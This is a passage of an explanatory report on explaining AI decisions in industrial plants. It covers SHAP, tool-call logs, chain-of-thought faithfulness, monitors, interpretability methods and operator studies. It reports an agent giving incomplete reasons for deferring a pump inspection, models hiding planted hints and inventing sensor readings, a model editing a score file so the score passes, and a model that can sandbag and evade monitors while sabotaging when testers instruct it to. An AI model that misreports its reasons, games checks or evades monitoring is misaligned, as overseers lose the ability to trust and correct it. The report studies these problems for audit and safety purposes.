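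Beechey and colleagues place the SHAP work on grid emergencies among the studies that explained the predicted value. Suppose a grid controller disconnects a town when the voltage falls. Low voltage worsens the expected outcome and so lowers the predicted value, which means SHAP gives it a negative attribution whether or not the disconnection was wise. To find out why the town lost power, an investigator needs an attribution for the action and a simulation of what would have happened if the controller had left the town connected.

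Other researchers have applied SHAP directly to the policies of controllers for traffic signals, drones, automatic docking and a robot moving a lever. This is closer to what an operator wants to know. But Beechey and colleagues point out that these studies assumed the inputs were independent, as the standard software does. The inputs to an industrial controller are rarely independent, because its actions change many of them together.

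The accuracy measurements described above all come from games and simulated tasks, whereas the engineers at Yokkaichi relied on their own sense of whether the controller's behaviour could be explained. A plant with a simulator could test an explanation without touching the live process. Suppose engineers believe that a distillation controller opens a steam valve because the outdoor temperature is falling. They could simulate 100 nights with a fall in temperature and 100 otherwise identical nights without one. If the valve opens on 95 of the cold nights and 5 of the others, they have good evidence that the fall in temperature causes the controller to open it. They could then repeat the cold nights with the controller's outdoor thermometer stuck at a mild reading. If steam use and product quality stay the same, the reading changes what the controller does but, like the feedstock flag, does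 not improve the result.

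## Explaining the decisions of language-model agents

A language-model agent may need a separate explanation method even though it writes reasons for its actions. Suppose a plant lets such an agent schedule its pump inspections. Pump P-7 is due for a bearing inspection on 12 October. The agent retrieves 30 days of vibration readings, which rise from 2.1 to 2.8 millimetres per second against an alarm limit of 4.5. It then reads the maintenance notes. A technician reports fitting a new bearing in June, and in another note a production planner asks maintenance not to stop the pump before the November shutdown. The agent moves the inspection to 16 November and writes: "Vibration is well below the limit and the bearing is new, so the inspection can wait." On 3 November the bearing fails, and an investigator asks why the agent deferred the inspection.

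The investigator could turn to five kinds of explanation:

- Token attributions, which score each word or passage in the agent's input. A variant scores each tool the agent could use.
- Attention weights from the underlying transformer.
- The agent's stated reasons, including any chain of thought it wrote before acting.
- The log of its tool calls.
- An analysis of the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers passed on while it processed the notes.

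The investigator mainly wants to know whether the planner's note changed the decision. If it did, the agent put production ahead of the pump's condition and left that out of its stated reasons.

### Agents in maintenance work

Published maintenance agents mostly give advice. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent tested on real data from 11 chillers. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, and the agent answers it by writing and running Python code. It can summarise years of work orders, forecast future ones and recommend new ones based on alerts and anomalies. A person still decides what to do with the IBM agent's recommendations, whereas the P-7 agent acts on its own decisions. The draft Annex 22 would bar the P-7 agent from critical uses in a medicines factory.

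Zhou and Patel also had to label the chillers' old work orders, which were in effect handwritten descriptions, full of jargon and often incomplete. The team drew up 137 failure and maintenance codes for the labels, with the help of language models and an ISO standard. If labelling like this gave a bearing failure the wrong code, an agent searching for bearing failures by code would miss it, and no explanation of the agent's reasoning would reveal the omission.

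*AssetOpsBench* (2025) provides a larger test bed, with 141 scenarios built on 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, and on 4,200 work orders from 11 years. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examines why agents fail on an industrial benchmark. Many of the failures were invented equipment identifiers, wrong event counts and fabricated sensor readings, which the paper classes as failures of data access. It proposes putting the plant's data in a knowledge graph, which stores items such as machines and events and the links between them, so that structured queries can do the counting and searching. This would also help with explanations, because an agent can reason correctly from a reading it has made up, and a statement such as "Vibration is 2.8, well below the limit" then looks no different from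 one based on real data.

### What a log of tool calls settles

The log for P-7 might look like this:

| Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Get vibration history, P-7, 30 days | 720 hourly readings, latest 2.8 mm/s |
| 02:14:09 | Get notes and work orders, P-7 | 6 documents, including the technician's and the planner's notes |
| 02:14:31 | Change inspection date, P-7 | 12 October changed to 16 November |

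The log shows that the rising vibration and the planner's note were both in the agent's input before it acted. It also shows that the agent never requested the bearing temperature or an oil analysis, which a human planner might have wanted. The investigator can also use the log to refute the agent's stated reasons. If none of the six documents mentioned a new bearing, the agent made that up. For the log to be reliable, the program that carries out the calls should write it, since a model that can fabricate a sensor reading can also fabricate a list of its own actions.

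For an agent that writes code, the log should include the code. Suppose the P-7 agent had averaged the readings over 30 days. A steady rise from 2.1 to 2.8 would average 2.45, which hides the trend. The saved code would be a completely faithful account of that calculation, but it would not explain why the model chose an average.

The log also doesn't show whether the planner's note made any difference. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) makes the same point about tools, which an agent may call often even if they contribute little to its answer.

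### Shapley values for tokens and tools

*TokenSHAP* (2024) applies Shapley values to the words of a prompt. It removes different combinations of words, runs the model on what is left and estimates each word's average contribution to the response. AgentSHAP does the same with tools. It runs the agent with all its tools, then with various subsets, and scores each subset by how similar the reply is to the one produced with all the tools. To measure similarity, it converts each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors' directions. Eight tools have 256 possible subsets, of which Horovicz's standard setting evaluates about 130.

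In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the scores were stable and sensible. For "Calculate (5+6)\*3", the calculator got the highest score in all three runs. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player, the expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced reply quality by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. This last result is weaker than it looks because quality and the scores were both based on similarity to the original reply, so a high score almost guarantees a large drop.

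Similarity is also a poor measure of a decision. In this invented example, the P-7 agent has two tools:

| Tools available | Reply | Similarity to full reply | Defers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Asks for data | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vibration history | "Do not defer the P-7 inspection." | 0.9 | 0 |
| Notes | Asks for vibration data | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | "Defer the P-7 inspection." | 1.0 | 1 |

If the payout is similarity to the original reply, the Shapley formula gives the vibration history 0.7 and the notes 0.1. Yet without the notes, the agent would have made the opposite decision in nearly the same words. If the payout is 1 for deferring and 0 for anything else, each tool gets 0.5. A firm that wants to explain an action should therefore base the payout on the action rather than the wording of the reply.

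Even the better score doesn't show that the tools here have an effect only in combination. Each would also get 0.5 if either one alone made the agent defer half the time. Horovicz acknowledges that AgentSHAP doesn't measure such combined effects directly. The method also covers only a single reply and ignores the order in which the agent calls its tools.

Words depend on each other even more than tools do. Suppose the planner wrote "Do not stop P-7 before the November shutdown". Removing "not" reverses the instruction, and removing "stop" makes it unclear. Most of the subsets in the SHAP calculation are fragments such as "P-7 before November", which the agent would never receive in service. The same problem arises with two redundant thermometers that suddenly disagree.

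The number of subsets also doubles with each added token. A 20-token sentence has just over a million, and the P-7 agent may have read several thousand tokens, so any method has to rely on a tiny sample. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that the ranking of words in Shapley explanations becomes markedly less stable as texts get longer, and that this is already visible at 20 tokens. It also warns against judging stability by the average error in the scores, because two runs can have very similar scores and still rank the words quite differently.

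The investigator can avoid most of this by scoring whole documents. The vibration history and the six notes are then seven players, which form 128 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all. The scores won't show which word mattered, but the investigator wanted to know about the note.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different decisions. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, analyse how this affects Shapley's guarantees. The shares normally add up to the total because the payouts of the intermediate subsets cancel out in the formula. If the software reruns the model each time a subset comes up, it may get different payouts for the same subset. The payouts then no longer cancel, and the shares need not add up to the total.

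Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee, but the result then depends on what that first answer happened to be. Suppose the agent defers in 80% of runs with the planner's note and in 30% without it. If the software runs each case once, there is a 24% chance that the agent defers both times and the comparison gives the note no credit. Running each of the 128 subsets 20 times would give a much better estimate but require 2,560 runs.

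Shortcuts that need less computation have their own faults. One is to remove each input once and record the change. Naudot and colleagues describe a case where two inputs matter only together. Removing either one destroys the whole effect, so each gets full credit and the shares add up to twice the total. Another varies only inputs that are close together in the text, and it can give different scores to two inputs that contribute equally.

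Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how freely it departs from its most probable next word, doesn't remove the randomness either. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) found that Shapley values based on GPT-4o's outputs still fluctuated noticeably at temperature zero, and attributed this to small numerical differences in the hardware.

An attention map of the same input would take much less computation to produce, but heavy attention on the planner's note would not show that the note changed the date.

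### Do the stated reasons match the decision?

Most people would accept the agent's sentence about low vibration and a new bearing as the explanation. To find out whether such text is faithful, researchers often ask a model a set of questions, then ask them again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether that influence appears in the reasoning text.

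*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these experiments. In an early one from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

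Those models are out of date. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models hints about the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Mehta also planted hints in more than 9,000 test cases, and reports in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2025) that models systematically underreported them.

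Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without an artificial, planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in contradictory answers. A model might answer yes when asked whether P-7 is more worn than P-8, and yes again when asked whether P-8 is more worn than P-7, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real basis for a sound comparison. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The final answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps.

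According to Barez and colleagues, a chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion depends on them, and they include every relevant cause. For P-7, the statement that vibration is below the limit is sound, since 2.8 is less than 4.5. The decision depends on that statement only if the agent would have kept the October date with vibration above the limit. The steps include every relevant cause only if the planner's note did not influence the decision.

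Barez and colleagues found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so. They regard chain of thought as useful for communication and debugging, but they object to treating it as a sufficient explanation without a separate test of what caused the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. They have a point. The P-7 agent may really have used the vibration data and the bearing's age, in which case its sentence is true, though it may be incomplete. Planted cues mainly test for omissions, so a low score doesn't mean that the rest of the text is invented. But an omission can be exactly what an investigator is looking for. They would read "The inspection can wait" differently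 if they knew that the agent would have refused to wait without the planner's request.

The plant can test this without access to the model's internals by running the agent with and without the planner's note. Suppose the agent defers the inspection in 46 of 50 runs with the note and 12 of 50 without it. The note then accounts for about 34 of the 46 deferrals. If only 10 of the 46 explanations mention the note, then in at least about 24 runs the agent deferred because of the note but gave other reasons.

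Engineers can also edit the reasoning text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then measured the effect on the answer. For the pump, an engineer could change 2.8 to 7.8 in the agent's reasoning and let it continue. If the agent still deferred the inspection, its decision probably did not depend on the sentence about vibration. The engineer would have to read the rest of the text, though, because the agent might have detected that 7.8 disagreed with the sensor data and gone back to 2.8. *Lie to Me* adds that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so a good result on mathematics problems is only weak evidence that reasoning in maintenance notes is faithful.

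### Reasoning text as an alarm

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's reasoning and looks for signs of trouble. It has an easier job than the investigator because it doesn't need a full account of any decision. In the 50 runs with the planner's note, a monitor that flagged every mention of production convenience would have caught 10 deferrals and missed the other 36, but 10 warnings may be enough to show the plant that its agent gives weight to such requests. Finding a bad reason in the reasoning text is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none.

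*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defends this use on the grounds that prompting a model to think in writing moves more of the relevant computation into words people can read. The paper accepts that text from an ordinary prompted model is less trustworthy, because training rewards that text, like any other output, for looking helpful and harmless. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls monitoring a significant opportunity but warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. The Forum recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to deploy a model.

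Monitorability is how easily a reader of a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour that matters. *Lie to Me* cites research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor when it omits key factors. Monitorability also varies sharply between model families, so a firm that switches to another supplier's model can't assume its old monitor will work as well.

A newer model from the same supplier can also be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts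 of sabotage.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra stays within its limits better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

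That last qualification is not very reassuring for plant operators. To defer an inspection, a model has to make a few comparisons and choose a date, which a capable model could do with little written reasoning. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Changes in how developers build models could make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until their models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

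### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can also look in the network's activations for the reason behind a decision. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Single units in a network rarely represent one concept, so the team trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they checked a graph by suppressing some of its features in the original model and observing whether the output changed as they expected from the graph.

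In one example, a model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated that the total was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from, and it is a good justification for the answer, but it doesn't describe what the network did.

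The researchers found worse mismatches between the model's stated reasoning and its actual computation when they asked for something it couldn't calculate, the cosine of 23,423. In one case the model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so it was apparently guessing. A log of tool calls would have exposed the false claim. In another case the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the last step was to multiply by 5, the model worked backwards and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to fit it. A log of tool calls would not have caught this, because the model called no tools.

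The same study also found faithful reasoning. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated the root of 64, and a wrong hint didn't change the result. In a medical example that resembles fault diagnosis, the prompt described a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what to check next. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, became active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. An equivalent result for P-7 would be valuable because it could show that the agent had identified bearing wear and deferred the inspection anyway.

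A newer method produces readings that are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises research that Gurnee and colleagues published in July, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the mathematics. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, it calculates

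J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is the vector at one position in that layer, and h_final is the vector in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 sample texts. Multiplying a vector from a new text by J, then applying the model's usual conversion from vectors to words, gives a ranked list of words.

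The researchers tested whether these words affected the model's answers by swapping them. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the list inside the model, and the model answered 8. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

Another swap shows why a model's account of its work can differ from the work. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The swapped pattern determined what Claude reported about the text but did not guide its writing.

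The most relevant example for auditors is a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead of the system. While it typed the false values, the lens picked up the word "manipulation", among others. If "shutdown" or "convenient" had ranked high while the P-7 agent chose its new date, the investigator would have a promising lead and could suppress the corresponding pattern to see whether the date changed.

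The absence of such words would prove much less. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts the model can write as a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. As the Spanish passage shows, information can shape an output without passing through those patterns.

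These methods are still some way from routine use in audits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases. Their prompts were short, and for the unfaithful calculations they already had a good idea of what they would find. An auditor would need to know how often the method misses a cause in a run of several thousand tokens, which can't be estimated from hand-picked successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer. In the pump case, the same limitation would make it hard to explain why the planner's note had any influence.

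Access is another obstacle, because a plant that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives text, not activations, so only the developer could run the analysis. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration on open-weight models, which a plant could run on its own computers. But the investigator can delete the planner's note and rerun the agent to find out whether the note mattered, without looking inside the model, if the supplier hasn't retired the version that made the decision.

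## How explanations perform in fault-finding and operator decisions

When a bearing fails in a real plant, there is usually no confirmed cause to check a tool's explanation against, so researchers test explanation methods on faults they created themselves. In these tests, SHAP and similar methods often point to the right part of the plant but are less reliable at picking out the sensor closest to the cause. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. Heatmaps helped factory inspectors catch an AI system's mistakes, for example, but didn't help radiologists do so. Almost none of this evidence comes from operators running a live plant.

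### Benchmarks with a known fault

The Tennessee Eastman process is a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) lists its 41 measurements, 12 valve or motor settings and 20 built-in disturbances, such as a sticking valve or a change in cooling water temperature. Researchers train a model to recognise the disturbances, switch one on, and check whether the explanation points to the variables that disturbance should affect first.

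Other industries have similar benchmarks. NASA's turbofan data come from simulated jet engines that run until they fail, with the wear in a known component. Nuclear researchers can start a leak in a plant simulator at a time and place of their choosing. For bearings, engineers damage the metal on purpose and record the vibration, and geometry then predicts what the damage should sound like. If a bearing has a chip in its outer ring, the balls hit the chip

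f = (n / 2) × s × (1 − d / D)

times per second, where n is the number of balls, s is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball and D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. (This version assumes that the balls press straight outwards.) With 9 balls, 30 turns per second and balls a fifth as wide as the circle, f is 108. An explanation for the diagnosis "damaged outer ring" should therefore highlight vibration at 108 Hz and its multiples. If it highlights 50 Hz instead, the model may have learned to recognise electrical interference on the test bench.

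These benchmarks are easier than a real plant. Usually only one thing goes wrong, it starts at a known moment, and the sensors work.

### Good accounts of the model, poor guides to the fault

*ABIGX* (2023) introduces an explanation method of the same name and, unusually, scores two things separately. It used 33 Tennessee Eastman variables and 14 faults. The root-cause score is the probability that a variable on the paper's list of true causes ranks above one that isn't on it, so a random order scores 0.5.

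The other scores measure faithfulness, much like the removal and retention tests on attention. One test copies faulty readings into data from normal operation, starting with the highest-ranked, and the model's confidence that there is a fault should rise quickly. The second test replaces faulty readings with normal ones in the same order, and confidence should fall quickly.

| Method | Root-cause score (random order = 0.5) | Confidence as faulty readings are added (higher is better) | Confidence as they are removed (lower is better) |
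|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | 0.573 | 0.732 | 0.133 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.415 | 0.886 | 0.043 |
| ABIGX | 0.557 | 0.890 | 0.032 |

Integrated gradients moves from a baseline to the current readings in small steps and adds up each reading's effect on the output. It described the network's behaviour almost as well as ABIGX did, but ranked the true causes worse than a random order would. The simple slope ranked the causes better than integrated gradients but described the network less well. ABIGX came close to the best score in every column, but its score of 0.557 for ranking causes is only slightly better than guessing.

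The results were worse for a network that detects faults without identifying them. All five methods tested on it had root-cause scores between 0.326 and 0.478. The paper did not test SHAP, but integrated gradients, like SHAP, divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the inputs, so there is little reason to expect SHAP to avoid the problem.

Images gave much better results. For maps of defective chips on silicon wafers, integrated gradients had a root-cause score of 0.814 and ABIGX 0.839. The defective spots in a wafer map are both the fault and the evidence the model needs to recognise it, whereas the cause of a fault in a chemical plant may be something no sensor measures.

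### Disputed answer keys

In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023), SHAP ranked the stripper's temperature first for Tennessee Eastman fault 10 and the reactor's temperature first for fault 11. Both matched what the paper calls the true root-cause features.

But fault 10 is a change in the temperature of one of the feeds, which the benchmark has no sensor for. The stripper's temperature is at best the nearest measured consequence. Gravanis and colleagues classify the fault as directly affecting the reactor, so a method that ranks the stripper first would be right according to the other paper but doubtful according to theirs.

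The papers also differ on fault 11, a disturbance in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Gravanis and colleagues applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a network that recognised this fault with 99% accuracy. SHAP ranked the reactor's temperature first and the flow of cooling water second, while integrated gradients reversed the order. If the reactor's temperature were the single right answer, only SHAP would pass. Gravanis and colleagues accept both answers, which seems more sensible because a technician following either ranking would check the same cooling system.

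Fault 8, a random change in the composition of a feed, is harder to explain. The network again recognised it with 99% accuracy, but the two methods selected different variables, none of which measures the feed. SHAP selected the compressor's power use and the temperature of the cooling water leaving the separator. Integrated gradients selected the flow of cooling water to the reactor and the temperature of that water as it leaves.

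Gravanis and colleagues considered SHAP more informative here because its two variables had moved further from normal. This is weak evidence, since a variable far downstream of the fault can also move a lot. They also averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after the fault began, which hides the order in which the variables moved. An engineer looking for the source would want that order, because the earliest change is often the closest to the cause.

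SHAP explanations can also be unstable in fault-finding. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) describes a study that used LIME and SHAP to locate damage in beams and had to add an index to compensate for unstable explanations.

### How a faithful explanation names the wrong sensor

Control loops are one reason an explanation may describe the model correctly but name the wrong part of the plant. Suppose the cooling water for the reactor in the earlier example becomes too warm. The controller opens the valve wider and the reactor returns to 80 °C, so the valve's position is now the only unusual reading. If a model correctly detects the fault from that reading, a faithful explanation will name the valve, but a technician who inspects the valve will find nothing wrong. Gravanis and colleagues note that the Tennessee Eastman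 control system responds to most disturbances by adjusting the reactor, which helps explain why the same few reactor variables appear in so many explanations.

Another reason is that a model trained to tell faults apart needs evidence against the alternatives. Suppose a plant can have a cooling fault, a feed fault or a pump fault, and each raises one sensor by 5 units. C, F and P are the three sensors' distances from normal. *ABIGX* derives the best weights for a simple linear classifier, which for three faults give

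cooling-fault score = 0.6 × C − 0.2 × F − 0.2 × P

During a cooling fault, C is 5, F and P are 0, and the score is 3. The SHAP values depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | C | F | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Training data, with equal shares of normal operation and each fault | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the second baseline, the feed sensor gets some credit for the diagnosis of a cooling fault, although the feed is fine and its reading is exactly normal. This attribution is faithful to the model, because a normal feed reading helps it rule out a feed fault. But an operator who saw the feed sensor listed as a contributor could easily send somebody to check the feed.

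*ABIGX* calls this kind of misplaced credit fault class smearing. It grows with the number of faults when explanations are based on the slope alone. With 3 faults, the irrelevant sensors together get two-thirds as much credit as the relevant one, and with 14 faults they get 93% as much. The paper proposes explaining only why the model predicted a fault rather than normal operation, not why it predicted this fault rather than another. A firm that uses SHAP can do something similar by taking its baseline only from normal operation.

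Some researchers add information about cause and effect. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) uses SHAP to select Tennessee Eastman variables, then applies algorithms that infer which variables influence which others. This could help an engineer trace a compressor reading back to a feed. However, the predictions were weak, and even a perfect explanation of a wrong diagnosis would mislead the engineer. With all 52 variables in the data set, the best of three models had a balanced accuracy of 0.684. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so rare faults count as much as common ones.

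An engineer can use a plant's existing drawing of its pipes and control loops to trace back from the sensors that an explanation highlights. For fault 8, SHAP and integrated gradients highlighted different variables, but the feed is upstream of all of them. Attributions may therefore be more useful for starting a search than for identifying a broken part.

### Three effects on people

An explanation can change how much people trust an AI system, how well they rely on it, and whether they notice when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Correct reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Noticing mistakes is part of correct reliance, but it must be measured separately because mistakes are rare. If a system is right 95 times out of 100, an operator who always follows it will also be right 95 times and may report high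 trust, but will catch none of the five mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and it leads to two kinds of error. Operators may do something wrong because the system recommended it, or miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm. The second kind matters more for autonomous decisions, since nobody asks the operator to approve each one.

### Heatmaps for inspectors and radiologists

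*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest industrial experiment. At a Siemens factory in Zug, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a reference picture of a good board and a quality score from an AI system. A random half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect. The researchers then ran a similar test online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

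| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

The heatmaps improved both kinds of reliance among the factory workers without slowing them down. Workers who saw the heatmaps found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for those who didn't. The workers were experienced and the images were real, so this is good evidence that heatmaps can help with this job.

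There is much less evidence on catching the AI's mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged 5 of the 200 boards, missing 2 defects and raising 3 false alarms. The difference between 86.4% and 96.9% therefore comes from how two groups of workers handled the same five images. The difference was statistically significant, but a different five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

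For the radiologists, the gain in accuracy came from following the AI more often. The AI judged 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly and 5 incorrectly. Without heatmaps, the average radiologist agreed with about 33 of the 45 correct judgments and overruled about 3 of the 5 mistakes. With heatmaps, the average radiologist agreed with about 37 correct judgments and overruled slightly fewer mistakes, about 2.5. Overall accuracy rose from about 71% to 79%. The radiologists found 90.4% of lesions with or without heatmaps.

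Senoner and colleagues suggest that explanations help experts both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Their factory results support both claims, but their medical results support only the first. The radiologists' improved accuracy would therefore be misleading evidence for a firm that wants explanations to help people catch the AI's errors.

The difference may lie in how easily people could check what the heatmap showed. A worker could compare a highlighted component with the same component in the reference picture, and if they matched, the AI had probably raised a false alarm. A radiologist had no healthy X-ray of the same patient for comparison, and a shadow on a lung is harder to judge than a missing component. Expertise probably mattered less, because when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised their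 balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the workers.

The Siemens heatmaps also served an unusually direct purpose by marking where a board differed from a good one, so they were inspection aids as much as explanations of the network. A SHAP chart of 40 process variables would give an operator much less to inspect.

### When the model is biased

Some of the best evidence on wrong predictions comes from medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a normal AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, give any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of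 the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. That last difference, about 2 points, was not statistically significant, so the heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, even though they could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

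A heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an image should warn people that the model may be wrong, but they have to know how to recognize the warning. EXPLAIN, a European research project on process industries, tested a similar tool for inspecting electronics. Some users suggested that unclear or incorrect explanations could show that the model had misread an image, and they proposed adding those images to the training data. A firm could teach inspectors to recognize these warnings by including known AI mistakes in the inspectors' training. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that firms shouldn't expect people to learn this unaided.

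Studies of other tasks also suggest caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested people on judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their performance, but explanations didn't improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

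*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this. The Siemens circuit-board results partly fit the pattern. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, but those with heatmaps did slightly better.

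These studies cover many tasks and mostly people who don't work in plants, so a firm can't use them to predict how explanations would affect decisions in a particular control room. They do show that the firm can't assume explanations will improve decisions there.

### Experts who misread SHAP plots

Data scientists, like operators, may have trouble with explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP and a second tool that displays a model simple enough to read directly. They watched and interviewed 11 people working with data that contained planted problems, then surveyed 197 more. Many participants trusted the plots too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some took the existence of a clear chart as a sign that the model was ready to use.

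This is a serious problem for the feature reviews in the draft Annex 22, because the reviewers may well be quality staff who know less about SHAP than these participants did. A firm could first test its reviewers by giving them SHAP plots from a model with a known fault, such as the vial camera that responds to reflections, and counting how many find the fault.

*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, concludes that SHAP, LIME and attention produce results that data scientists can interpret but factory operators can rarely act on. It describes a system that monitors workers for fatigue, in which SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. Even if that explanation is correct, a supervisor would still have to decide whether the worker needs a break, a different task or a doctor.

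### What plant operators told EXPLAIN

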